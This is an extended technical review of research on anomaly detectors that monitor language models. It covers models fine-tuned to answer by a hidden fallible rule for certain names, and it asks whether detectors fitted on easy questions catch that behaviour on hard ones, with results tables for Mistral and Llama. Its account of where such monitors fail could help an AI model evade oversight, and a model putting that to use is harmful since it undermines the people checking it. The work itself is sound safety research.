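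If the hard city questions are no harder for the model than the easy ones, they can still test whether a detector works on obscure names, but not whether it works when the model has trouble recalling the answer. A detector might pass either test and fail the other. The authors set comes closer to testing both, because the models did badly on its obscure books, but it contains only one kind of fact.

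Mallen and colleagues also warn against treating the models' accuracy as a measure of how hard the questions are for people. Difficulty for people limits a real trusted set, and a score can track difficulty for models without tracking difficulty for people.

Measures of difficulty often disagree even outside factual recall. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared seven measures on science questions, general-knowledge trivia and maths problems. Six used human notions of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh used the loss of smaller models. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose on nearly all of the measures, but the correlations between them were fairly low.

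Because the correlations are low, the choice of score largely determines which questions count as hard. If two scores were unrelated, 25% of the questions in the hardest quarter on one would also be in the hardest quarter on the other. With a correlation of 0.3 and normally distributed scores, the overlap would be about 38%. A detector that works on questions about obscure books may therefore have been tested on few of the questions that are hard by another measure. Hase and colleagues recommend testing with several measures, and this applies to anomaly detectors too.

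### When the score determines the answer

In the population set, the difficulty score also determines the correct answer. The easiest quarter contains the largest cities, all of which have more than 30,000 people, so the correct answer is always yes. Johnston and colleagues report that 100% of the easy Alice examples they checked were true and 0% of the hard ones were. Mallen and colleagues left this set out of their anomaly-detection results because its easy quarter has only true labels. Their detector relies on probes, which can't learn to separate true from false without examples of both.

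SciQ has nearly the same problem. According to Johnston and colleagues, over 99% of its easy examples were true and over 99% of its hard ones were false. The earlier EleutherAI post puts both figures at over 95%, which is consistent with this. Johnston and colleagues call the imbalance in these two sets "extreme and unintended", but they kept both sets to see how the label shift would affect detectors.

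Neither team explains how the imbalance in SciQ arose, but a bias in the Pythia models could have caused it. Suppose the models can't answer the questions and assign "yes" a probability of 70% every time. The loss is then 0.36 when the right answer is yes and 1.20 when it is no. Ranking by loss would put all the "yes" questions ahead of all the "no" questions, even though none is harder than another. The sentiment and inference sets also use Pythia losses but have much smaller imbalances, perhaps because the models were better at those tasks or less biased towards one answer.

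Hase and colleagues did not use answer length as a measure of difficulty for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions, because it would have split the data exactly into questions answered "no" and questions answered "yes".

The capitals set has a different problem because Bob's largest-city rule also depends on population. Few small towns are the largest in their state or province, so Alice and Bob should both say no on most hard questions, but they have more chances to disagree on easy ones. A detector that partly relies on the answer itself would have less information for telling the characters apart on hard questions, even if the model still used two different methods. Johnston and colleagues report separate results for questions on which the two characters agree and disagree, which helps reveal this effect.

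Researchers could fix most of these problems when they write the questions. For the population set, they could ask whether each city has more than half, or more than twice, its actual population. The answer would then be yes for half the cities at every size. For SciQ, they could offer each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and average the two losses. Every question in the example above would get the same score, 0.78, and the scores should be equal because the models were guessing on all of them. A quicker fix would be to rank the true and false examples separately and take the easiest quarter of each.

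### Testing along a difficulty gradient

To learn whether difficulty makes a detector fail, researchers need to fix the score, fit one detector on easy Alice prompts and another on hard ones, and test each on both levels. Only a laboratory can do this, since it requires verified answers to hard questions. The table gives invented AUROCs for three of the four combinations.

| Fitted on | Tested on | AUROC (invented) | What the result measures |
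|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 0.95 | whether the detector works when nothing shifts |
| Hard | Hard | 0.85 | whether hard anomalies are detectable with a matching trusted set |
| Easy | Hard | 0.70 | how the detector does in its intended use |

This detector's AUROC falls by 0.25 from easy to hard questions. A drop of 0.10 remains even when the trusted set matches the test questions in difficulty, so hard anomalies must be harder to detect, perhaps because the model has no clear answer for Bob's rule to replace. The other 0.15 comes from fitting the detector on easy questions. If the AUROC had been 0.70 in all three rows, the detector would be weak, but difficulty would not be the reason.

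The fourth combination, fitting on hard questions and testing on easy ones, shows whether difficulty and the anomaly shift the activations in the same direction. Swapping the two sets of questions changes δ to −δ, which flips the sign of the cross term 2δᵀΣ⁻¹a. In the earlier two-dimensional example with a = (−2, 0), the detector had an AUROC of 0.10 when fitted on easy questions and tested on hard ones, and it would have an AUROC of 0.92 with the sets swapped. A large difference between the two AUROCs would be evidence that the detector is partly measuring difficulty.

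EleutherAI's post describes two extra groups of prompts, one of easy Alice prompts that the detector has not seen and one of easy Bob prompts. This existing data would allow a test of how a detector trained on easy questions does on other easy questions, which the published tables lack.

Everything except difficulty should stay the same across these comparisons. Johnston and colleagues took their trusted questions from the data used to fine-tune the model, while their test questions were new to it. The characters' names also differed between the two sets. A detector could have responded to either change instead of to difficulty. Mallen and colleagues avoided the first problem by fitting their probes on questions held back from fine-tuning. The trusted sets should also be the same size, because a larger set gives a better estimate of the covariance. Hase and colleagues kept sizes equal when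 they trained models on easy and hard questions, using 160 examples of each in their probing and fine-tuning experiments. They repeated the training with five random selections.

The middle half of the questions is also worth testing, because the two extremes alone can't show whether a detector gets worse gradually or works well until the questions become very obscure. A slightly harder trusted set might be enough if the decline is gradual, but otherwise users would need to find where the detector stops working. Testing the middle would also expose a bad difficulty score. If the model's accuracy on Alice prompts were lowest there, as it might be for cities with about 30,000 people, the score would not be ranking questions by how hard they are for the model.

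Each difficulty level should have equal numbers of true and false answers, and a similar share of questions on which Alice and Bob agree. It would also help to report results separately for Alice prompts the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong, because flagging a correct answer about a small town is a more serious error than flagging a wrong one.

AUROC alone may not show a rise in false alarms, so the test should also fix a cut-off on easy questions and apply it at every level. The cut-off should be set using easy Alice prompts that were not used to fit the detector, because the examples used to estimate the mean and covariance tend to fall closer to that mean than new ones do. Researchers can then report the share of normal answers flagged and the share of anomalies caught at each level. Enough easy prompts should exceed the cut-off to give a reliable estimate of the false-alarm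 rate. If 10 of 1,000 exceed it, the estimated rate is 1%, but the true rate on easy questions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8%. With a cut-off that flags 5%, 50 prompts would exceed it, giving a steadier baseline for measuring how much the rate rises on harder questions.

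## Testing detectors with varied names on Mistral and Llama

In the original quirky question sets, every normal prompt named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob. A detector fitted only on Alice prompts could therefore score well by reacting to an unfamiliar name, without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer. Mallen and colleagues fitted their detectors to the outputs of probes on easy questions, and tried several kinds of probe. With the best kind, the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95 on hard questions across eleven question sets, and above 0.99 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in.

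Johnston and colleagues repeated the test with varied names and more detectors. EleutherAI first described the work in two research posts, one on the model Mistral 7B v0.1 and a later one on Llama 3.1 8B. A paper covering both models followed in April 2025, and Johnston and colleagues presented it at a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Sixteen names for each character

The team replaced Alice with 16 "Alice-like" names, which call for correct answers, and Bob with 16 "Bob-like" names, which call for the fallible rule. They fine-tuned the models on all 32 names so that the models could learn which group each name belonged to. The trusted set used only four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used the other twelve and twelve Bob-like ones. Because every name in the test set was new to the detector, it could no longer separate the two groups just by noticing unfamiliar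 names.

Several things changed at once between the trusted set and the test set:

| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | easiest quarter | hardest quarter |
| Names | 4 Alice-like | 12 other Alice-like, 12 Bob-like |
| Questions | part of the fine-tuning data | new to the model |
| Correct answers in the population set | all yes | all no |

The team fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each question set and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out questions. The models often learned to answer correctly before they began to answer differently for Bob-like names. On some question sets, they started to overfit, getting worse on new questions, before they learned Bob's rule.

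In its post on Mistral, EleutherAI dropped half of the recall questions because it could not get the models to follow Bob's rule well enough on them. The dropped sets were capitals, which asks whether a town is a state capital, and authors, which asks who wrote an obscure book. Neither set appears in the paper's results.

The two remaining recall sets are about cities. In the hemisphere set, Bob's rule is to say yes if the city's longitude is greater than zero. Birdsville is south of the equator but east of Greenwich, so Alice should say no and Bob should say yes. In the population set, Bob's rule is to say yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries.

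### What varying the names did

Johnston and colleagues measured the effect of the names by running the same detector, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, with fixed and with varied names. Varied names did not improve detection on any question set except modular addition, and on many sets they made it much worse. Both versions used easy trusted questions and hard test questions, so a change in difficulty can't explain the drop.

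EleutherAI also retested the method of Mallen and colleagues, which measures distance on the outputs of probes that predict the model's answer. Its performance fell significantly with varied names, although the team had expected them to matter little because a good probe for the answer should ignore who is supposed to be giving it.

The drop suggests that the earlier detectors relied partly on the name, as the team had suspected, but the comparison doesn't separate this from two other possible effects of varying the names. First, the detector estimates normal variation from four names and is then applied to twelve others, some of which may push the activations of normal prompts away from the trusted mean. Second, each version presumably needed its own fine-tuning, and a model that has to sort 32 names into two groups may learn Bob's rule less thoroughly than one that only has to recognise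 "Bob".

Even with varied names, a detector may respond to which group a name belongs to rather than to how the model answers. Some evidence for this comes from questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance in EleutherAI's post had an AUROC of 1.000 on population questions, whether the characters agreed or disagreed. On hemisphere questions, it was 0.988 when they agreed and 0.991 when they disagreed. The detector could evidently flag a Bob prompt even when Bob's answer matched Alice's. It might have detected a different way of reaching the same answer, which is what Christiano wanted, or only that the model had recognised a Bob-like name.

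The distinction matters to a user only if one can occur without the other. If a model misbehaves in response to a recognisable cue, a detector might catch it through the model's representation of that cue. But if a model answers honestly when questions are easy and switches to a fallible rule whenever they are hard, there would be no separate cue like Bob's name, and the detector would have to distinguish the change of rule from the change in difficulty.

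EleutherAI also looked for where Mistral switches between characters. The team estimated the effect of replacing activations from an Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt, one connection at a time. A connection between the network's last two layers had a large effect for several question sets, and the post's plotted examples include the population and hemisphere sets. The team suggests that the model may work out both answers and choose between them at the end. If so, it might recall a city in much the same way for both characters, and a detector would find little difference in the recall itself. This analysis can't serve as an anomaly detector because it needs matched Bob prompts.

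### What the detectors measured

Most of the detectors used activations directly. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, the team tried the local outlier factor, which compares an example's distance from its nearest trusted neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own nearest neighbours. This can help when the trusted examples form several clusters, since their overall average may fall in an empty region between them.

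Another family of detectors used attribution patching, a quick way to estimate the effect of altering part of the network. For each attention head, a component that moves information between words, the team estimated how replacing its output with its average would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". The estimate multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the preference is to that output. For example, if a head's output is 0.5 above its average and the gradient is 4, replacing it with the average should lower the preference by about 2. The detector looked for unusual patterns in these estimated effects. The team hoped these patterns would capture how the model reached an answer, which raw activations might not reveal. A variant, called probe shift, estimated effects on a probe that predicts the model's answer.

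For Llama, the team also used tools trained on the base model before it learned to imitate the two characters. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One score counts the features that are active on a new prompt but were never active on the trusted set. Question difficulty seems especially likely to affect this score, because a question about Birdsville might activate a feature for remote Australian towns that no question about a large city had activated. A normalising flow is a learned, reversible transformation that turns the complicated distribution of activations into a simple one, where unusual values should be easier to recognise.

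Two further methods did not model the trusted set. One measured how much the model's answer moved when the prompt suggested that the answer might be no, and averaged an AUROC of 0.506 on Mistral, about the same as guessing. The other was a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged only 0.642, but its scores varied widely by subject. Combined across layers, the probe reached 0.912 on population questions and 0.842 on hemisphere questions, but 0.41 to 0.61 on the other sets that had a combined score.

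Both accounts of the work give that result less attention than it deserves. The misconception probe was trained on labelled statements instead of easy city questions, so it avoids the mismatch between an easy trusted set and a hard test set. Its AUROC was still 0.899 on population questions where Bob's rule gave the correct answer, so it was not simply detecting false answers. Perhaps Mistral represented the Bob-like characters as people who are often mistaken about geography.

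### Recall compared with arithmetic

The table gives the paper's AUROCs on hard questions, first the average across detectors and then the best detector's. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

| Question set | Mean, Mistral | Mean, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
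| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

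The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic for both models. On the two recall sets, they worked well for Mistral but barely beat guessing for Llama. An average over all the question sets hides these differences. With the Mahalanobis distance, Llama's AUROC was 0.96 or higher on all five arithmetic sets and between 0.37 and 0.54 on the rest, for an average of 0.741.

The arithmetic results show that a detector fitted on easy questions can work on the hardest quarter, even with new names and new questions. They are weaker evidence about recall, because making a sum harder is a different kind of change from making a city more obscure. The recall results on Mistral are stronger evidence that detectors can work on questions about obscure cities.

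These are the scores of different detectors on the city questions. Each score combines all the layers that the detector used, and a dash means that neither the posts nor the paper lists a score. The Mahalanobis scores for Mistral come from EleutherAI's post, and the rest come from the paper.

| Detector | Mistral, population | Mistral, hemisphere | Llama, population | Llama, hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
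| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.491 | 0.517 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.987 | 0.846 | 0.581 | 0.583 |
| Attribution patching, local outlier factor | 0.909 | 0.853 | 0.479 | 0.537 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.978 | 0.941 | 0.484 | 0.528 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of new features | – | – | 0.481 | 0.501 |
| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis distance | – | – | 0.475 | 0.491 |
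| Quantum entropy (offline) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.622 |

Some of the Mistral scores here are higher than the "best" scores in the previous table. That table leaves out offline detectors such as quantum entropy, which use the unlabelled test batch. The paper gives no combined-layer score for the Mahalanobis distance on these two sets, but at layer 25 alone it reports 0.947 for population and 0.796 for hemisphere.

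How a user combines the layers can matter as much as which detector they choose. In EleutherAI's post, the Mahalanobis distance on population questions had an average AUROC of 0.635 when the team scored Mistral's layers separately, but an AUROC of 1.000 when it combined them. Researchers with labelled Bob prompts can see which option works best, but someone looking for unknown anomalies has no such labels. The team acknowledges that high accuracy on some question sets depends on settings that may be hard to tune.

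Anomalies in SciQ were hard to detect on both models. On Mistral, a version of the Mahalanobis distance that keeps only the directions with the most variation had an AUROC of 0.496 on SciQ questions where Alice and Bob agreed, but 0.195 where they disagreed. A detector's ranking should reverse like this when nearly all trusted answers are "true" and nearly all correct test answers are "false". But the answers in the population set reversed in a similar way, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance still ranked its disagreements perfectly on Mistral. So a change in the mix of answers can ruin a detector, but doesn't always.

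### Why switching detectors did not help

Most of the activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same question sets and at the same layers. Across those sets and layers, Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and those of the local outlier factor. The correlation with the sparse-autoencoder count was 0.99. They concluded that activation-based detectors mostly draw the same distinctions.

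These correlations are weaker evidence for that than they look, because they compare how well the detectors did on whole question sets, not which prompts each one flagged. The autoencoder, which the team tested only on Llama, has AUROCs near 1 for arithmetic and near 0.5 for everything else. Any two detectors with that pattern would have a correlation close to 1, even if they disagreed about individual prompts.

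Still, the failure on Llama's city questions is unlikely to be specific to the Mahalanobis distance. Applying the same distance after a normalising flow gave almost identical results, which surprised the team because the flow should change the shape of the data considerably. The flow's own measure of how unlikely an example was did worse, averaging 0.581. EleutherAI suggests that fine-tuning or the prompts had moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. The autoencoder may have a related weakness, since its dictionary was made before Llama learned about Bob.

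Attribution patching gave somewhat different information from the Mahalanobis distance, and the AUROCs of the two had a correlation of 0.60. On NLI questions with Mistral, the local outlier factor reached 0.957 with attribution patching and 0.513 with activations. On the city questions, however, attribution patching was usually worse than activations for Mistral and no better for Llama. Simply combining the two families brought no overall improvement. In a forum summary, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* says that none of the new methods consistently beat those that use only activations.

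### Whether Llama had learned Bob's rule

If a model gives the same answers for both characters, a detector that can't tell them apart hasn't missed any anomalous behaviour. The team therefore measured quirkiness, or how much a model's answers change when the character in the prompt is switched. They compared the model's loss on each character's answers:

q(Alice) = loss on Bob's answer − loss on Alice's answer, for an Alice prompt

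q(Bob) = loss on Alice's answer − loss on Bob's answer, for a Bob prompt

A positive value means that the model favours the answer it is supposed to give. The paper averages the two, while the post on Llama takes the smaller one. (The post's wording reverses the second difference, but its interpretation only makes sense with the order above.)

Whether a model counts as quirky can depend on whether we use the average or the smaller value. Suppose the characters disagree, and the model gives Alice's answer a probability of 90% on Alice prompts and 60% on Bob prompts. Then q(Alice) is about 2.2 and q(Bob) about −0.4. The model counts as quirky by the paper's measure, which is the average (0.9), but not by the post's, which is the smaller value (−0.4). The post's result seems more useful here, because the model still prefers the correct answer for both characters.

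On Bob prompts, Llama gave more weight to the correct answer than Mistral did, and it was less confident overall on non-arithmetic questions. EleutherAI reports that the smaller value was below zero for Llama on SciQ, NLI and hemisphere questions. The hemisphere AUROC of 0.524 is therefore not evidence that a detector missed a working anomaly.

The sources disagree on which models failed to learn the rule:

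| Source | Mistral failed on | Llama failed on |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's post on Mistral | capitals, authors | capitals, authors |
| Paper, methods section | modular addition, authors | SciQ, hemisphere, authors |
| Paper, results section | – | NLI, SciQ, hemisphere |
| EleutherAI's post on Llama | – | SciQ, NLI, hemisphere |

The methods section also says that the team excluded these failures from the results, but the paper's tables include modular addition for Mistral, and SciQ and hemisphere for Llama. The methods and results sections may disagree partly because they use different tests, since the first refers to training loss and the second to behaviour on the evaluation questions. For the two recall sets with published scores, the later sources agree that Llama learned the population rule but not the hemisphere rule.

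The population set was therefore the only test of recall on Llama in which there was something to detect. Detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.494 on it, and the best in the paper's summary reached 0.581. Llama had also learned Bob's rule on the sentiment set, and most detectors did poorly there too, though one based on probe shift reached 0.741.

EleutherAI considers Llama "unambiguously quirky" even where detection was poor. It finds this discouraging because a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that the detectors would not reliably flag. The evidence supports this view for the population and sentiment questions, but not for the three sets on which the post's measure was negative.

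Low quirkiness still seems to be part of the explanation. On Llama, question sets with higher quirkiness tended to have higher AUROCs. But the arithmetic sets had strong quirks and nearly perfect detection, so the correlation could reflect some other difference between arithmetic and the other tasks. The relationship was weaker on Mistral, where modular addition had low quirkiness but a best AUROC of 0.999. A detector could hardly score that well from changes in the answers, which again suggests that it was detecting the model's recognition of Bob-like names.

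EleutherAI doubts that longer fine-tuning would have made Llama much quirkier, because the team had already trained it until its loss on held-out questions began to rise. A different fine-tuning method might have worked better. The average activations for Alice and Bob prompts were also closer together in Llama than in Mistral, which would make detection harder regardless of how difficult the trusted questions were. Johnston and colleagues suggest that models trained on more text may be harder to monitor this way, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

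### What data the offline detectors had

Offline detectors performed best overall. Quantum entropy averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, and scored 1.000 on both of Mistral's city sets. How much we can infer about difficulty from these scores depends on what data the detector used.

EleutherAI's post on Mistral and the paper both say that offline detectors had the trusted set and the test set, with labels showing which set each example came from but not which examples were anomalous. EleutherAI's post on Llama says they had easy normal examples and easy quirky ones. On the first account, the detector already had the hard questions it was tested on. On the second, it had examples of Bob's behaviour but no hard questions, so it would still have had to apply what it learned from easy questions to hard ones.

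The first account is more likely to be right for Mistral, because the paper and the Mistral post both give it and report the same average of 0.936. If it is right, quantum entropy's perfect scores on the city questions show that Mistral's activations separate the characters on hard questions, but they don't show that a detector can find the difference from easy questions alone. The Mahalanobis scores of 1.000 and 0.988 are better evidence that a detector can, since the Mahalanobis detector had only the trusted set.

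On the same account, difficulty would be a less likely explanation for the failure on Llama. Quantum entropy reached only 0.538 on population questions even though it could use the hard test batch, which should have helped more if the main problem had been that the trusted questions were too easy. This suggests that the difference between Alice and Bob in Llama is small or well hidden, but the test isn't decisive because the score still measures distance from the mean of the easy trusted data.

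### Separating difficulty from the other changes

The team fitted and tested detectors on the same question splits for both models. The detectors failed on Llama but not on Mistral, so something about Llama must have contributed besides the difficulty of the population questions. It may have been a weaker quirk or a different internal representation of the characters.

Difficulty could still have interacted with that. Perhaps Llama separates the characters clearly when asked about Tokyo but not about Birdsville, while Mistral separates them for both. An AUROC on easy questions would help settle this, but neither the paper nor the tables in EleutherAI's two posts give one.

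A low score on easy questions would mean that difficulty isn't needed to explain the failure. A high score would be harder to interpret, because the test questions differ from the trusted ones in more than difficulty. For instance, the model was fine-tuned on the trusted questions, which may have made its activations on them unusually uniform. Small departures from those activations would then produce large Mahalanobis distances, and ordinary differences between new questions could hide the difference between Alice and Bob.

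The extra easy prompts that EleutherAI set aside could only partly fill the gap. Their Alice group uses the same four names as the trusted set, while their Bob group uses only names that are new to the detector. A detector could therefore score well by separating familiar names from new ones, which is the flaw the experiment was meant to remove. Comparing its score on these prompts with the published scores would exaggerate the effect of difficulty.

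A fairer test would use the same 24 names for easy and hard questions, and only questions that the model was not trained on. EleutherAI has released the code for its detectors but warns that it may be difficult to use.

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones in this design. On Mistral, the detectors ranked hard Bob prompts above hard Alice prompts almost perfectly, even with all the changes made at once. Obscure cities therefore did not spoil the ranking, and they may have helped it if difficulty happened to push the activations in the same direction as Bob's rule. But the published results include no false-alarm rates, so a threshold chosen on easy questions might still have flagged every hard Alice prompt.

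### After the experiment

In its post on Llama, EleutherAI said it was giving anomaly detection a lower priority and might return to it with a substantially new approach. The team had found that weak quirks explained only some of the poor results. In the later paper, Johnston and colleagues suggest that simple detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but say that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests. Because performance varied so much between tasks and models, they recommend testing on data that closely resembles the intended use.

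A replication on newer models would be valuable, but none seems to have appeared by October 2026. In a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite the quirky models as a way to study anomalous behaviour. Their method consistently reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several kinds of backdoor in language models. In a backdoor test, a planted trigger sets the anomalous inputs apart, so a high score doesn't show that the method would avoid flagging correct answers about obscure towns.

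## How hard questions move a model's activations

An AUROC on hard questions measures how well a detector ranked them, but not how far their activations lay from those of the easy questions in the trusted set. EleutherAI also plotted some of Mistral's activations, and the plots partly show where the hard questions' activations lay.

### Two question sets in Mistral

Each layer of Mistral computes 4,096 numbers for every word or word fragment, too many to plot directly. EleutherAI reduced them with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction along which the examples vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. A plot of these two therefore shows the largest differences in the data, whatever causes them. The team also used UMAP, which places examples with similar activations close together on a flat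 map.

On the population questions, the examples formed clear clusters at layer 1, but these matched none of the classes the team had labelled (normal or anomalous, trusted or test, true or false, and whether Alice and Bob agree). At layer 16, the first component clearly separated normal from anomalous examples, and the second largely separated the easy trusted examples from the hard normal ones. By layer 28, the clusters were further apart, and new structure had appeared that also matched none of the labelled classes.

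The difficulty score for this set is the negative logarithm of the city's population, so EleutherAI suggests the second component may track log population. But the component could partly reflect other changes between the trusted set and the test set, such as the new names or the switch in correct answers from yes to no. EleutherAI says a different direction seemed to correspond to true and false, but this could be checked only on the Bob prompts, because true and false coincide exactly with easy and hard among the Alice prompts.

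A cleaner check would use only the hard Alice prompts, which all have "no" as the correct answer and draw on the same twelve names. If an example's position along the second component still changed steadily with log population, differences in the answer or the names could not explain the trend.

Even then, the component might track fame instead of size. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted how often country names appear in a model's training text and found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of those counts and of the countries' areas. A model could therefore do fairly well at picking the larger of two countries by choosing the one that appears more often in its training text. A detector would respond to a direction that tracks either size or fame, since Birdsville is both small and rarely mentioned.

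Difficulty and Bob's rule can interact, making the cross term nonzero, even though principal components are always at right angles. This is because the detector rescales the activations by the trusted set's covariance, and directions at right angles before the rescaling may not be afterwards. Suppose Bob's rule moves the activations three units to the right and difficulty moves them three units up. If the trusted examples have variance 1 in both directions and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the average gap between anomalous and normal scores is 12 on easy questions and 0 on hard ones. If Bob's rule moved the activations to the left instead, the gap on hard questions would be 24. The plots can't show which case is closer to the truth.

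The sentiment questions, which ask about a passage in the prompt, looked quite different. At layer 16, true examples separated from false ones, and questions on which Alice and Bob agreed separated less cleanly from those on which they disagreed. Easy and hard examples did not separate in either kind of plot, and neither did normal and anomalous ones. At layer 28, normal and anomalous examples separated slightly, mostly where Alice and Bob agreed and the answer was true.

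Harder questions therefore don't always produce a visible shift. Difficulty also probably doesn't explain the poor detection on sentiment, because the plots show little difference between Alice and Bob in the first place. But we can't assume that hard recall questions would also produce no visible shift, because, unlike hard sentiment questions, they can ask about unfamiliar names.

A plot like this may also not show a real shift. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a direction for problem difficulty that exists in the full set of activations but is hard to see in low-dimensional views. A plot of the top components leaves out the low-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily.

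### How far apart Alice and Bob are

EleutherAI summarised the difference between the characters with one number for each layer:

S = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / tr(Σ)

Here μ(Alice) and μ(Bob) are the average activations on the hard test prompts for each character. The denominator is their total variance, summed over every direction with both characters combined. If the groups are the same size, the difference between their averages accounts for S/4 of the total variance, so an S of 0.1 corresponds to 2.5%.

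Separation this small was usually enough. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A simplified calculation gives a similar range. Suppose that the activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions, and that the trusted set has the same mean and covariance as the hard Alice prompts. The Mahalanobis distance then gives these results:

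| Separation, S | Share of total variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 0.75% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.999 |

Even a small share of the total is large compared with the variance in any single direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the close match with the observed range is partly luck.

Unequal variance might also explain three exceptions, on the population, addition and subtraction sets, where particular layers of Mistral had fairly high AUROCs despite low separation. S compares the distance between the characters with the total variance, while the Mahalanobis distance compares it with the variance along the direction in which they differ. If Alice and Bob differed along a direction in which the activations otherwise varied little, a detector could tell them apart even though S was small.

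SciQ was the opposite exception, as its characters were well separated but detection was poor. Johnston and colleagues suggest that SciQ's extreme label shift may have contributed. S wouldn't reflect that shift because it uses only the hard prompts, not the trusted set.

The exception is informative because S predicted detection well on the other sets. S leaves out the easy questions, so it should have predicted detection badly if the move from easy to hard questions had been the main reason detectors failed. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's, which suggests that its detectors failed mainly because its activations for Alice and Bob were too close together.

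Difficulty may still have brought the characters' activations closer together, if Llama separates them on easy questions but not on hard ones. Calculating S on the extra easy prompts that EleutherAI set aside would help test this. Those prompts are a poor test of a detector because their names overlap with those in the trusted set, but the overlap matters less for S, which doesn't use the trusted set.

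A high S also doesn't guarantee few false alarms. In the calculation above with S = 0.1, suppose that hard questions also shift every example at right angles to the difference between Alice and Bob, and that the squared length of this shift is ten times the squared distance between them. The AUROC falls only from 0.999 to 0.97, but the average score of a normal answer doubles from about 4,100 to 8,300. A cut-off that flags 1% of normal answers to easy questions then flags practically every normal answer to hard ones.

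Nobody can use S to find out in advance whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires labelled anomalous examples. It can explain a failure only after someone has found the anomalies by other means. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the models' outputs, using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Three measures of the outputs were only weakly related to separation in the activations:

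| Measure of the outputs | R² with separation in the activations |
|---|---|
| The same separation formula, applied to the logits | 0.09 |
| Difference between Alice's and Bob's logits | 0.18 |
| Total variance of the logits | 0.21 |

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other explains. Only the total variance can be measured without labelled anomalies, and it explains 21% of the variation. A user who saw that a model's answers were varied and confident could still tell little about whether its activations separated normal from anomalous behaviour.

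### Traces of fame in factual recall

Studies of unmodified models give better evidence that obscure names produce different activations. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active almost exclusively on one group, and found some that distinguished known from unknown names across all four types. The best features were in the middle layers.

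When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, the model refused to answer nearly every question. The feature also weakened the attention heads that normally fetch facts about a name. The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B, though the effect on refusals was smaller. This is the base model on which EleutherAI's detectors had failed to separate Alice from Bob on the city questions.

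An unfamiliar name may therefore change how the model recalls facts, as well as moving its activations. This means a correct answer about an obscure town may not be normal. If the model can't recall the town and answers "no" because few small towns are capitals, it has reached the right answer for a different reason. An alarm might then be justified by Christiano's standard.

That study defined known and unknown names by what the model could recall. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) instead chose names by fame. It used four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four subjects (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), it compared 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka asked each model who or what each name referred to, and read the activations before the model began its answer.

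One of the measures needed no training. It calculates how concentrated a layer's activity is:

IPR = Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is neuron i's share of the layer's total squared activation. The measure is 1 if one neuron accounts for all the activity, and 0.001 if a thousand neurons contribute equally. This measure, or a related one based on entropy, separated famous names from real obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 for every subject and model size. These values are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best layer and count a reversed ranking as a success. The same procedure averaged about 0.65 on a similar comparison with shuffled labels. Even so, the difference between famous and obscure names was clearly large.

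It was much easier to detect from the activations whether an athlete was famous than whether the model's answer was correct. The smallest model's activations separated famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly, but the model described only 6 of the 42 famous athletes correctly, even under a lenient standard, while the largest model described 33. Among the famous athletes, neither the concentration measures nor trained probes consistently separated correct answers from wrong ones. The best credible result was a probe with an AUROC of 0.929 on the largest model. Brzezinka calls this result suggestive, and only nine athletes in that comparison had wrong answers.

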